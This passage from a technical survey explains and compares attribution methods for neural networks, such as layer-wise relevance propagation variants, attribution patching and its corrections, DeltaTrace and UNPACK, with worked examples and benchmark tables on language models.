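Each new architecture has tended to need its own LRP rules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, which has rules for 47 basic operations, such as additions and matrix products, instead of for whole layers. When an operation needs values that the software didn't store, DynamicLRP waits to divide the score until it has collected those values further down the network. These rules covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including image, speech and language models. On an image transformer, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP's result of 1.46 in a test that hides parts of the picture.

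Finding a rule for an operation is easier than choosing the right one. Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing the relevance of a sum in proportion to the absolute size of its terms. For the sum $2 - 1$, the terms get two thirds and one third, so the second term gets positive relevance even though it lowers the result. The basic rule gives them 2 and −1, which also add up to 1.

Some researchers choose the rules by experiment. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) studies models that process a cell's genes much as a language model processes tokens. For each architecture, it chose the combination of rules that did best in gene-masking tests. With those rules, LRP beat the other methods on every architecture. This is a sensible way to choose, but it no longer relies on conservation to identify the correct division.

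*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) uses game theory to look for a common account of all these rules. Two players move through the network from the output to the input. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is stops or continues to a neuron below, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. An input's attribution score is the weight the resulting paths place on it for one player minus the weight they place on it for the other. Gradients correspond to the equilibrium of one such game, and a family of LRP rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately corresponds to the equilibrium of another. According to the paper, the architecture alone does not determine which game to use.

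In one of its experiments, the researchers replaced an image transformer's learned weights with random ones. The LRP rule's heatmaps still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, higher than for any other method tested. Part of a plausible-looking heatmap can evidently come from the picture and the architecture rather than from anything the network learned.

### Comparing relevance with leaving tokens out

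Relevance is a causal effect when the model is a weighted sum of its inputs. If $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the basic rule gives input $i$ a relevance of $w_i x_i$, and setting that input to zero lowers the output by exactly that amount. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of this agreement remains in networks with attention by comparing relevance with leave-one-out, the causal effect of removing one input.

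They begin with $f = x_1x_2x_3$ at the input $(2,3,4)$, where the output is 24. A program can compute this as $(x_1x_2)x_3$ or as $x_1(x_2x_3)$. AttnLRP's equal split gives different answers:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP rule, $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AttnLRP rule, $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

The two programs compute the same function, so no experiment on the inputs could tell them apart. The last row shows a more basic obstacle, because the inputs interact and their effects add up to 72. A rule that conserves a total of 24 cannot match the sizes of those effects. At best, it could rank the inputs correctly.

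You et al. repeated the comparison with two small attention networks that classified handwritten digits. Neither network had a softmax, and they shared the same weights, differing only in the order of their matrix products. The AttnLRP scores of the two networks had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, gave identical scores for both networks, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out. So a method's scores can be independent of how a program groups its matrix products and still poorly predict the effects of removing inputs.

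The main experiment used BERT, a 12-layer model that reads text in both directions, on two sets of movie reviews, SST (single sentences) and IMDB (longer reviews). The researchers masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the predicted class's logit, and correlated these changes with each method's scores. They also removed tokens cumulatively, once starting with the most relevant and once starting with the least relevant, and measured the gap between the two curves. A larger gap means the ranking better separates important tokens from unimportant ones.

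| Method | SST: correlation | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

CP-LRP, which ignores queries and keys, agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did on SST. On IMDB, the two methods performed about equally. Even the best correlation, 0.52, is too low to treat a single token's relevance as the effect of removing it.

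Despite the low correlations, the gaps on IMDB were more than twice as large for both LRP methods as for the leave-one-out ranking itself. A long review probably expresses its opinion several times, so removing one word changes the output little, and that change is a poor guide to the effect of removing many words together. The same is true of the small network with two sufficient inputs. The low correlations therefore show that LRP scores are not single-token effects, but they don't prove that LRP finds the wrong tokens.

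You et al. blame the equal split of products and the softmax rule. The softmax rule extrapolates from how attention responds to a tiny change, which can poorly predict the effect of removing a token. To locate the problem, they replaced AttnLRP with fixed attention in some of the layers. On SST, fixing attention in the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, while fixing it in the first six raised it only to 0.29. They conclude that softmax does the most harm in the middle and late layers.

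That conclusion is less certain for longer texts. On IMDB, fixing the first seven layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30, but fixing only the last two lowered it to 0.20. The comparison can't isolate the effect of softmax, because fixing the attention weights also removes the equal split between weights and values. Masking a token also gives the model an unusual input, as You and colleagues acknowledge.

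You et al. suggest treating an entire attention block as one unit during propagation, so that the result no longer depends on how its products are grouped. They did not build or test this fix for transformers. Image researchers have used a similar method, merging normalization layers with their neighbors before applying layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues instead compared methods without changing the input. They used about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences in which a noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and its verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". With each method, they attributed the logit difference between the singular and plural verb forms to the input tokens, then checked whether the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

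ALTI-Logit, one of the competitors, extends ALTI to a chosen logit. It splits the logit among attention and MLP blocks and traces the attention part back to the tokens, but doesn't trace the MLP part any further. In the table, LRP means the version with fixed attention.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
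| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| Gradient size | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama but came third on GPT-2, and the larger Llama and GPT-2 models showed the same difference. Arras and colleagues can't yet explain it, since the two architectures share most of their components. We therefore can't assume that the rule that works best on one model will work best on a new one.

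The test assumes that a model which picks the right verb form does so because of the subject. This is reasonable but not certain, because a model could use other clues, and Arras and colleagues didn't replace the subject to find out. They also checked whether the subject had positive relevance and all other tokens had zero or negative relevance. By this measure, all three decomposition methods did worse than random scores. Arras and colleagues regard this as a fault in the measure, since other words may well deserve positive relevance. In any case, the sign of a token's relevance doesn't show whether the token was part of the grammatical evidence.

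### Propagating the target instead of the score

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, pass a vector backward rather than a quantity of relevance. Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP) takes the chosen word's column of the unembedding matrix as its target $t$ and works out, block by block, which direction in the earlier residual stream corresponds to it:

$$t^{\text{mid}} = t^{l+1} + g_{\text{MLP}}(t^{l+1}), \qquad t^{l} = t^{\text{mid}} + g_{\text{attn}}(t^{\text{mid}})$$

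The functions $g$ apply linear approximations of the blocks in reverse, using activations stored during the forward pass. The first term in each equation is the skip connection. At the embedding layer, a token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the target passed back to its position. The same backward pass scores every attention head and neuron.

Inside each attention head, LTP gives the value, query and key routes default weights of one half, one quarter and one quarter. AttnLRP's repeated halving produces the same proportions. Putting all the weight on the value route would give the fixed-attention approach of CP-LRP.

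The researchers tested the token scores on Llama 3.1 8B by replacing the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens with zeros, and then by doing the same to all the other tokens. LTP had the best combined score on factual prompts, reading comprehension and movie reviews. Its lead was large on reviews (30.2 against 11.9 for the next best method) and small on reading comprehension (74.8 against 72.4 for plain averaged attention weights). However, the comparison did not include LRP or AttnLRP, the methods most similar to LTP, and zero embeddings are a doubtful baseline for text.

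A comparison with activation patching gives better evidence. Jantsch and colleagues scored all 1,024 attention heads with both methods on 200 IOI prompts and found a correlation of 0.80. Of the 20 heads that each method ranked highest, 14 were the same. Among the heads with a noticeable causal effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the signs always agreed. Over all heads, the rank correlation was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. This result covers only heads on one task, so it doesn't show that the token scores are equally accurate. It does make relevance-style rules attractive for estimating patching effects with little compute.

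LTP achieves this agreement without conserving the logit. It uses AttnLRP's approximation for softmax, which loses relevance at every layer. On 200 factual prompts, the normalized gap between the target logit and the sum of the token scores was 0.73 for LTP and 1.01 for gradient times input. If "normalized" means relative to the logit, as seems likely, the token scores leave most of the logit unaccounted for in both methods.

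The best weights also depended on what LTP was scoring. For tokens, it worked best with 50–70% of the weight on the routes that carry content, which are the values in attention and their counterpart in the MLP blocks. For heads and neurons, it worked best with about 20% on those routes and the rest on queries, keys and gates. Jantsch and colleagues chose 50% as a compromise.

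## Estimating a patch's effect with one backward pass

Exact activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component at every token position. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model. An estimate that takes little compute can at least show which few of these are worth testing exactly.

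The standard estimate is attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching*. It uses two forward passes and one backward pass, about as much computation as four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching estimates all of those effects with about 30,000 times less computation.

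### Gradient times difference

Let $a$ be a component's activation in the run that the patch would change, and $a' = a + \delta$ its activation in the other run. Let $M(a)$ be the output measure, such as a logit difference, when this component has the value $a$ and the model recomputes everything after it. Attribution patching replaces the true curve of $M$ with a straight line that has the same slope at $a$:

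$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

The estimate is a first-order Taylor approximation. One backward pass produces the gradient for every activation in the network, so each component's effect can be estimated by multiplying its gradient by the difference between its clean and corrupted activations, entry by entry, and summing the results. A gradient from the corrupted run estimates denoising effects, and one from the clean run estimates noising effects.

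The same formula, applied to the embeddings, gives each input token a score. Nanda expects poor results from this, because words are discrete and the points between two embeddings don't correspond to any input the model has processed.

In the small network with two sufficient inputs, the output is flat at $(1,1)$, so both gradients are 0 and each input gets a score of 0. These scores match the effect of noising each input alone, but miss the drop of 1 when both inputs are set to 0. The denoising estimate is wrong even for a single input. At $(0,0)$ the first ReLU is exactly at its kink, where software usually sets the slope to 0, so the estimate for each input is 0, although the true effect is 1.

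### Where the straight line fails

Attention weights close to 0 or 1 cause some of the largest errors. If only one key's attention score changes, the softmax makes that key's weight a sigmoid, or S-shaped, function of the score. Suppose the patch lowers the score from 6 to 0. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5, but the linear estimate gives a fall of only 0.015 because the curve is nearly flat at 6. If the patch instead raises the score from 0 to 6, the estimate gives a rise of 1.5, which is three times the true rise and more than any attention weight can rise.

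Underestimates do more harm here than overestimates because researchers usually run exact patches only on the highest-scoring components. Those patches expose any component that doesn't matter, but an important component wrongly scored near zero goes untested. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, and use the gradient only to estimate how the change in weights affects the output. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

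They also found important components whose effects nearly cancel. If a neuron adds 10 to the output directly and subtracts 9 through later layers, its true effect is 1. A 10% error in the second part turns −9 into −9.9, and the estimated total shrinks to 0.1. Their remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes one backward pass per layer. In Pythia-12B, two of the neurons it recovered had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects. A third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect routes.

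The estimate also tends to be worse for large patches. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found good estimates for attention heads and their queries, keys and values, but bad ones for the first MLP block and for the whole residual stream at a position. This is partly because LayerNorm cancels changes in a vector's length, so the estimated effect of any change along the vector's own direction is zero. This causes little error for small patches, which are nearly perpendicular to the stream, but more for a patch of the entire stream.

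Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error into two parts:

$$\Delta - \nabla_a M\cdot\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \text{remainder}$$

The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of $M$, so the first term measures how much the slope changes along the patch. This curvature comes mostly from the rest of the network, not from the patched component's own activation function. Across three model families, it was 2 to 66 times the activation function's local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based on local curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

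Zhang and Wang use one more backward pass to compute the curvature term, which they add to the estimate. For large patches, they divide the change into several steps and correct each one. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B. They also divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. But the method assumes a smooth network. A ReLU has no curvature except at its kink, so in the small network the correction is zero and the denoising estimate remains wrong.

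A few exact patches can also help correct the estimates for unpatched components, because the errors follow patterns. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error, and that a component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt. On a single prompt, their method patches a small sample of components exactly, shifts all the other estimates by the sample's median error, and uses the remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using every exact patch on the largest estimates. Errors learned from earlier prompts were more helpful for estimating a component's average effect over many prompts, where they reduced the error by 75–79% for factual completion.

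### Averaging the slope along a path

First-order estimates can be accurate even for large patches. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that their median error for patching a whole state was only 0.05–3.8%, depending on the model. The main exception was Gemma-2-9B, because it passes its final logits through a function that flattens large values. Measuring the slope halfway between the two activations can also help. On the paper's test sets with mirrored patches, this should in theory roughly halve the remaining error and reverse its sign, and the sign did reverse in 880 of 882 cases.

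Integrated gradients goes further and averages the slope over the whole path. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced it in their paper on baselines. For an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the score of input $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all the input values move together in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$. Adding up the slopes along this path gives the total change in $f$, so the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$.

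In the small network, the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ passes through the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$. The slope for each input is 1 while $\alpha$ is below one half, and 0 after that. The average slope is 0.5, so each input gets 0.5, which gives the correct total of 1. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a few points. With five points, at $\alpha = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8$ and 1, the slope is 1 at two, so each input gets 0.4 instead of 0.5.

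Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied this idea to edges, the connections from one component's output to a later component's input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. Edge attribution patching scores the edge from $u$ to $v$ by multiplying the change in $u$'s output by the gradient at $v$'s input:

$$\text{score}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $z_u$ is the clean output of $u$ and $z'_u$ is the corrupted one. EAP-IG averages the gradient over runs on blends of the clean and corrupted embeddings, and five blends were enough. It can also use the divergence between the patched and unpatched output distributions as the loss. With the ordinary method, every edge would score zero under this loss, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero on the clean run and so its gradient there is zero.

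Hanna and colleagues tested the scores by building circuits from them. They kept up to 1,000 or 2,000 edges, set all the others to their corrupted values, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. On all six tasks, the circuits from EAP-IG were at least about as faithful as those from the ordinary method. On subject-verb agreement, the ordinary method's circuits preserved none of the performance until they had 1,000 edges. But on the IOI task, circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when the researchers used the logit difference, while those from exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

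The reason for EAP-IG's improvement is less clear than it first appears. Its scores correlated above 0.8 with those from exact patching, higher than the ordinary method's on every task. But their total error wasn't consistently lower, and the ordinary method came closer to the exact ranking over all the edges. EAP-IG was better at ranking the few dozen most important edges, which matter most for a circuit.

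Connecting an edge to an input token also requires a separate score for each token position. Many methods add an edge's scores over all positions, so +100 at one token and −100 at another become 0. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, tested how often this cancellation matters on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. When they added absolute scores instead of signed ones, 17.1% of the top 1% of edges changed, compared with 3.9% when they only changed the sample of prompts. Their method scores each position separately. For edges that cross positions, it recomputes the attention head's output with one changed query, key or value and multiplies the change in that output by the gradient.

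### Relevance coefficients in place of gradients

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the difference between activations but multiply it by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation instead of the gradient:

$$\text{RelP} = (a' - a)\cdot\rho$$

The coefficient $\rho$ comes from a backward pass with modified rules, so it takes as much compute as attribution patching. The rules treat normalization divisors as constants, which removes the LayerNorm problem. For an activation function such as $\text{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, they hold $\Phi(x)$ constant and use it as the slope, which is the slope of the line from the origin to the current point on the curve. At $x = -1$ this slope is 0.16, while the gradient is −0.08.

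The researchers compared both estimates with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in which the two names swap roles. The table gives the Pearson correlation with the exact effects, with AtP standing for attribution patching:

| Model | Residual stream: AtP | Residual stream: RelP | Attention: AtP | Attention: RelP | MLP: AtP | MLP: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
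| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

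RelP won 23 of the 24 comparisons and lost only on attention outputs in GPT-2 small. The gains were largest in the residual stream and the MLP blocks, where Nanda had found the worst estimates. The gains for attention outputs were mostly small, perhaps because attribution patching was already accurate there and the experiment used no special rule for attention.

The results for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, are much weaker. A correlation of 0.55 to 0.62 is useful for choosing which patches to run exactly, but not for replacing them. Pearson correlation also depends heavily on the few largest effects, and all of these numbers come from one task.

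Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also compared RelP with integrated gradients on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The two methods found similarly faithful circuits, although integrated gradients needed ten steps. But RelP takes its coefficients from a single run, so it can't account for what happens between the two activations. In the small network at $(1,1)$, RelP gives each input a score of 0, as the gradient and the basic relevance rule do.

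### Secant slopes

A tangent slope is the slope of a curve at one point. If we instead take the secant slope, which is the slope of the line between two points on the curve, multiplying it by the change in input gives the exact change in output. In the attention example, where the score falls from 6 to 0, the tangent slope is 0.0025 at 6 and 0.25 at 0, and the secant slope is 0.083.

*DeltaTrace* (October 2026) builds a whole backward pass out of secant slopes:

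1. Run the model on the original prompt followed by a fixed response. Add up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens to get the score $F_1$.
2. Replace all the prompt tokens under study with end-of-sequence tokens and run the model on the same response to get $F_0$. The difference to explain is $\Delta F = F_1 - F_0$.
3. Start from the score with a slope of 1 and work backward. At each operation, use the values from both runs to find slopes that convert the changes in its inputs into the exact change in its output, and multiply them by the slope already computed for that output.
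4. At the embeddings, multiply each token's slopes by the change in its embedding and add up the products.

For an activation function that turns $a$ into $h$, step 3 is

$$m_a = \frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}\, m_h$$

where $m$ is the slope from an activation to the final score and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the original and reference runs. Ordinary backpropagation would use the tangent slope at $a_1$. The slope times the change has the same total before and after every operation, so the token scores $A_i$ add up to the measured difference, $\sum_i A_i = \Delta F$. A positive score means that the token supported the response, and a negative score means that it counted against it.

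In the small network, the first ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 2, so its secant slope is 1. The second ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its secant slope is 0.5. The network's output is the first neuron minus the second, so each network input has a slope of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ and a score of 0.5.

Products need another rule because both factors can change at once. For attention weights $P$ and values $V$, part of the change in $PV$ comes from the two changes together, and DeltaTrace gives half of that part to each:

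$$\Delta(PV) = \bar{P}\,\Delta V + \Delta P\,\bar{V}$$

The bars denote averages over the two runs. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the value from 1 to 3, so their product rises from 0.2 to 2.4. The change in the value contributes $0.5 \times 2 = 1.0$ and the change in the weight contributes $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$, which add up to the full rise of 2.2.

The weight's share then passes through the softmax. For each attention score $z_i$ with weight $p_i$, the rule is

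$$\Delta p_i = \ell_i\Big(\Delta z_i - \frac{\sum_j \ell_j \Delta z_j}{\sum_j \ell_j}\Big), \qquad \ell_i = \frac{p_{1,i} - p_{0,i}}{\ln p_{1,i} - \ln p_{0,i}}$$

A weight rises only if its score rises by more than the weighted average change across all the scores, because tokens compete for attention. Adding the same number to every score in both runs does not affect this estimate, but it does change AttnLRP's relevances.

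### Credit through a linear-attention memory

Some newer models replace most of their attention layers with linear attention, which keeps a memory of fixed size instead of looking back at every earlier token. DeltaTrace handles a type called Gated DeltaNet. Its memory is a matrix $S_t$ that stores values under keys. At each token, the layer shrinks the old memory by a retention gate $\alpha_t$, looks up what the memory already holds under the key $k_t$, and writes a correction toward the new value $v_t$, scaled by a write gate $\beta_t$:

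$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t\,\beta_t\big(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}^{\top} k_t\big)^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t^{\top} q_t$$

The model uses the query $q_t$ to read the output $o_t$ from the memory. DeltaTrace follows the memory's updates from later tokens to earlier ones. At each step, it adds the slopes from the current output to those from later memory states, then distributes the sum among the previous memory, the key, the value and the two gates.

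Nearly every step multiplies quantities that have all changed. For example, the change in the retained memory $\alpha S$ can be written as either $\alpha_1 \Delta S + S_0\,\Delta\alpha$ or $\alpha_0 \Delta S + S_1\,\Delta\alpha$. DeltaTrace carries each version separately through the layer's entire memory sequence, then averages the resulting slopes. Both versions reproduce the change exactly, so their average does too.

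### Results against FlashTrace and AttnLRP

The paper tested DeltaTrace on 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. The deletion test masks the highest-ranked tokens in 20 steps and measures the area under the curve of the response's remaining score, called RISE. A lower area means that the ranking found tokens whose removal quickly hurt the response. The recall test counts how much of the known evidence is among the top-ranked tokens. FlashTrace is a competing method designed for long responses. These are some of the results on Qwen3-8B:

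| Task | RISE: FlashTrace | RISE: AttnLRP | RISE: DeltaTrace | Recall: FlashTrace | Recall: AttnLRP | Recall: DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up 2 keys | 0.068 | 0.196 | 0.072 | 46% | 21% | 67% |
| Look up 4 keys | 0.113 | 0.263 | 0.145 | 40% | 20% | 47% |
| Look up 8 keys | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.429 | 8% | 8% | 14% |
| Find 8 values of one key | 0.183 | 0.285 | 0.116 | 20% | 16% | 25% |
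| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 0.033 | 0.155 | 0.028 | 75% | 88% | 85% |
| MATH | 0.349 | 0.368 | 0.232 | – | – | – |

DeltaTrace had the best RISE on 10 of the 13 tasks. FlashTrace did better on the three tasks with several keys, and AttnLRP also did better on the one with eight keys. MAS is a related measure that also accounts for whether the sizes of the scores match the falling curve. DeltaTrace had the best MAS on 11 tasks, all except those with four and eight keys. AttnLRP's recall on HotpotQA was higher by one example out of 48.

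In the multi-key results, DeltaTrace oddly found more of the evidence than either competitor but did worse when the test deleted its top tokens. Finding the sentences a person would mark as evidence evidently differs from finding the tokens whose removal degrades the response most.

On Qwen3.5-9B, which combines ordinary attention with Gated DeltaNet, the paper compared DeltaTrace only with FlashTrace. DeltaTrace had the lower RISE on 9 of 13 tasks and the lower MAS on 12. Its RISE was higher on the same three multi-key tasks and slightly higher on a task that follows a variable through ten assignments. The deletion test probably favors DeltaTrace, because it masks tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses as its reference. A test that replaced words with other plausible words would be more demanding.

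### Why an exact total doesn't fix the shares

For the small network, the estimates and the exact effects of changing one input are:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at $(1,1)$ times difference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Secant slopes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Exact noising effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact denoising effect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The scores of 0.5 divide the measured drop of 1 when both inputs go to 0, but no experiment on a single input gives 0.5. For the same reason, the sum of DeltaTrace's scores for the tokens in a passage is that passage's share of the joint effect, not the effect of masking the passage alone, unless the passage contains all the masked tokens.

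Equal shares are easy to defend here because the formula treats the two inputs identically, but most functions lack this symmetry. For example, $f = x_1x_2^2$ rises from 0 to 1 between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Integrated gradients gives one third to $x_1$ and two thirds to $x_2$. Secant slopes give one half to each if the program computes $x_1 \times (x_2^2)$, but one quarter to $x_1$ and three quarters to $x_2$ if it computes $(x_1x_2) \times x_2$. All three divisions add up to 1, and no measurement of $f$ could show that any one of them is right.

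Even the equal split of a single product is a choice. In the attention example, the weight could instead get $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ and the value $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$, which also add up to 2.2. This is the result of changing the value first and the weight second. DeltaTrace averages the two possible orders, which treats both factors the same way, but the model doesn't change them in any order.

Dividing an output among layers involves the same freedom. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) applies a model's final step to the residual stream after each of several chosen layers to get the probability of a word, then credits each layer with the rise since the previous chosen one. The credits always add up to the total rise. In an example with Llama 3.2 1B, layer 12 gets 0.959 of the probability of "capital", but this includes whatever the layers below it that weren't chosen contributed. Adding layer 6 to the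 chosen layers could move much of that credit to layer 6 without any change to the model.

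## Graphs that hold the nonlinear parts fixed

In a linear network, each input contributes its value times a fixed weight, so there is only one way to divide credit among the inputs. UNPACK and Anthropic's attribution graphs simplify a transformer by holding its attention weights and normalization divisors at the values they took on one prompt. Both methods then draw the network as a graph and trace credit back along its edges toward the token embeddings.

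For example, suppose a head attends to two tokens with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the values at those tokens are 2 and 5. The output is $1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3$, so the first token contributes 1.8. If a token with a value of 0 replaces it and the weights stay fixed, the output falls by 1.8. But the new token may also attract less attention. If the weights become 0.2 and 0.8, the output rises to 4. The contribution of 1.8 correctly describes what the head computed for the original input, but using it to predict the effect of the replacement gives the wrong direction.

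### UNPACK: every component as a lookup

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, start by observing that attention heads and MLP blocks have the same form, $\phi(S)\,U$. The scores $S$ measure how well the current vector matches a set of keys, the function $\phi$ turns them into weights, and the weights mix a set of values $U$.

| | Attention head | MLP block |
|---|---|---|
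| Entries | Token positions | Neurons |
| Scores $S$ | Query times key | Input times $W_{\text{in}}$ |
| Function $\phi$ | Softmax | Activation function, such as ReLU |
| Values $U$ | Vectors read from the positions | Rows of $W_{\text{out}}$ |

Their method, UNPACK, needs one ordinary run and no gradients. It first gives each component credit for what it added to the chosen word's logit, compared with the average word. It then divides the credit in two stages, which it repeats at every component it reaches:

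1. Divide the component's credit $I$ among its entries, according to how much of the output each one supplied:

$$I_i = I\,\frac{\phi(S)_i\,(U_i\cdot d)}{\sum_k \phi(S)_k\,(U_k\cdot d)}$$

The direction $d$ is the chosen word's direction at the top of the network, and the block's own output further down.

2. Divide each entry's credit among the earlier components that built it. For a neuron, these are the components that wrote its input. For an attention head, the credit splits into three equal parts. The key branch goes to the components that made the source position match, the query branch to those that made the current position look for it, and the value branch to those that wrote what the head copied.

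Credit that reaches a token's embedding counts toward that token's score. The second "John" in the Mary and John prompt can get credit through the query branch for redirecting attention, which it doesn't get under CP-LRP. The split into equal thirds is a choice, much like AttnLRP's split into halves, and Chen and colleagues used it in all their tests.

UNPACK also limits the effect of near-cancellation by keeping each denominator at or above 0.8 times the sum of its terms' absolute values. In the small network with two sufficient inputs, the neurons supply 2 and −1 at $(1,1)$. Their sum is 1, but the floor raises the denominator to 2.4, so the neurons get 0.83 and −0.42. UNPACK ignores biases, so each neuron splits its credit equally between the inputs, and each input ends up with 0.21. Without the floor, each would get 0.5. The floor therefore leaves more than half of the output unattributed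 here, but it seems necessary in real models. In a test on 15 prompts, the token rankings were no better than chance without it and about equally good for every floor from 0.2 upward.

### Checks against ablation and the IOI circuit

Chen and colleagues first tested the graph's connection strengths in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They subtracted one component's output from the inputs to all later attention blocks, or to all later MLP blocks, and measured the rise in perplexity. Among components in the same layer, the rank correlation between connection strength and the rise in perplexity was 0.72–0.86 for attention and 0.86–0.96 for MLPs. These results are strong, but they don't test the two-stage division, because UNPACK computes the connection strengths before it passes any credit backward.

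The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small provides a test of the division, because path patching had already shown which heads feed which, and through which of their inputs. Chen and colleagues restarted UNPACK from the receiving heads on 100 prompts and ranked the earlier heads by credit, leaving out layer 0:

| Sending heads | Receiving heads | Branch | Median rank | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Inhibition | Name Mover | Query | 1 | 100% |
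| S-Inhibition | Name Mover | Key | 10 | 48% |
| Duplicate Token | S-Inhibition | Value | 1 | 95% |
| Induction | S-Inhibition | Value | 2 | 96% |
| Previous Token | Induction | Key | 3 | 98% |

Path patching had found all of these connections except the one in the second row. So UNPACK recovered both the right heads and the right branch without a comparison prompt.

The researchers tested the token scores on 300 ordinary sentences by setting embeddings to zero from most to least important, then in the reverse order. The scores did well. The area between the two probability curves was 0.085 for UNPACK, 0.084 for Information Flow Routes, 0.066 for AttnLRP and 0.049 for CP-LRP. The difference between the top two is negligible, but UNPACK's scores can also be negative and depend on the word being explained.

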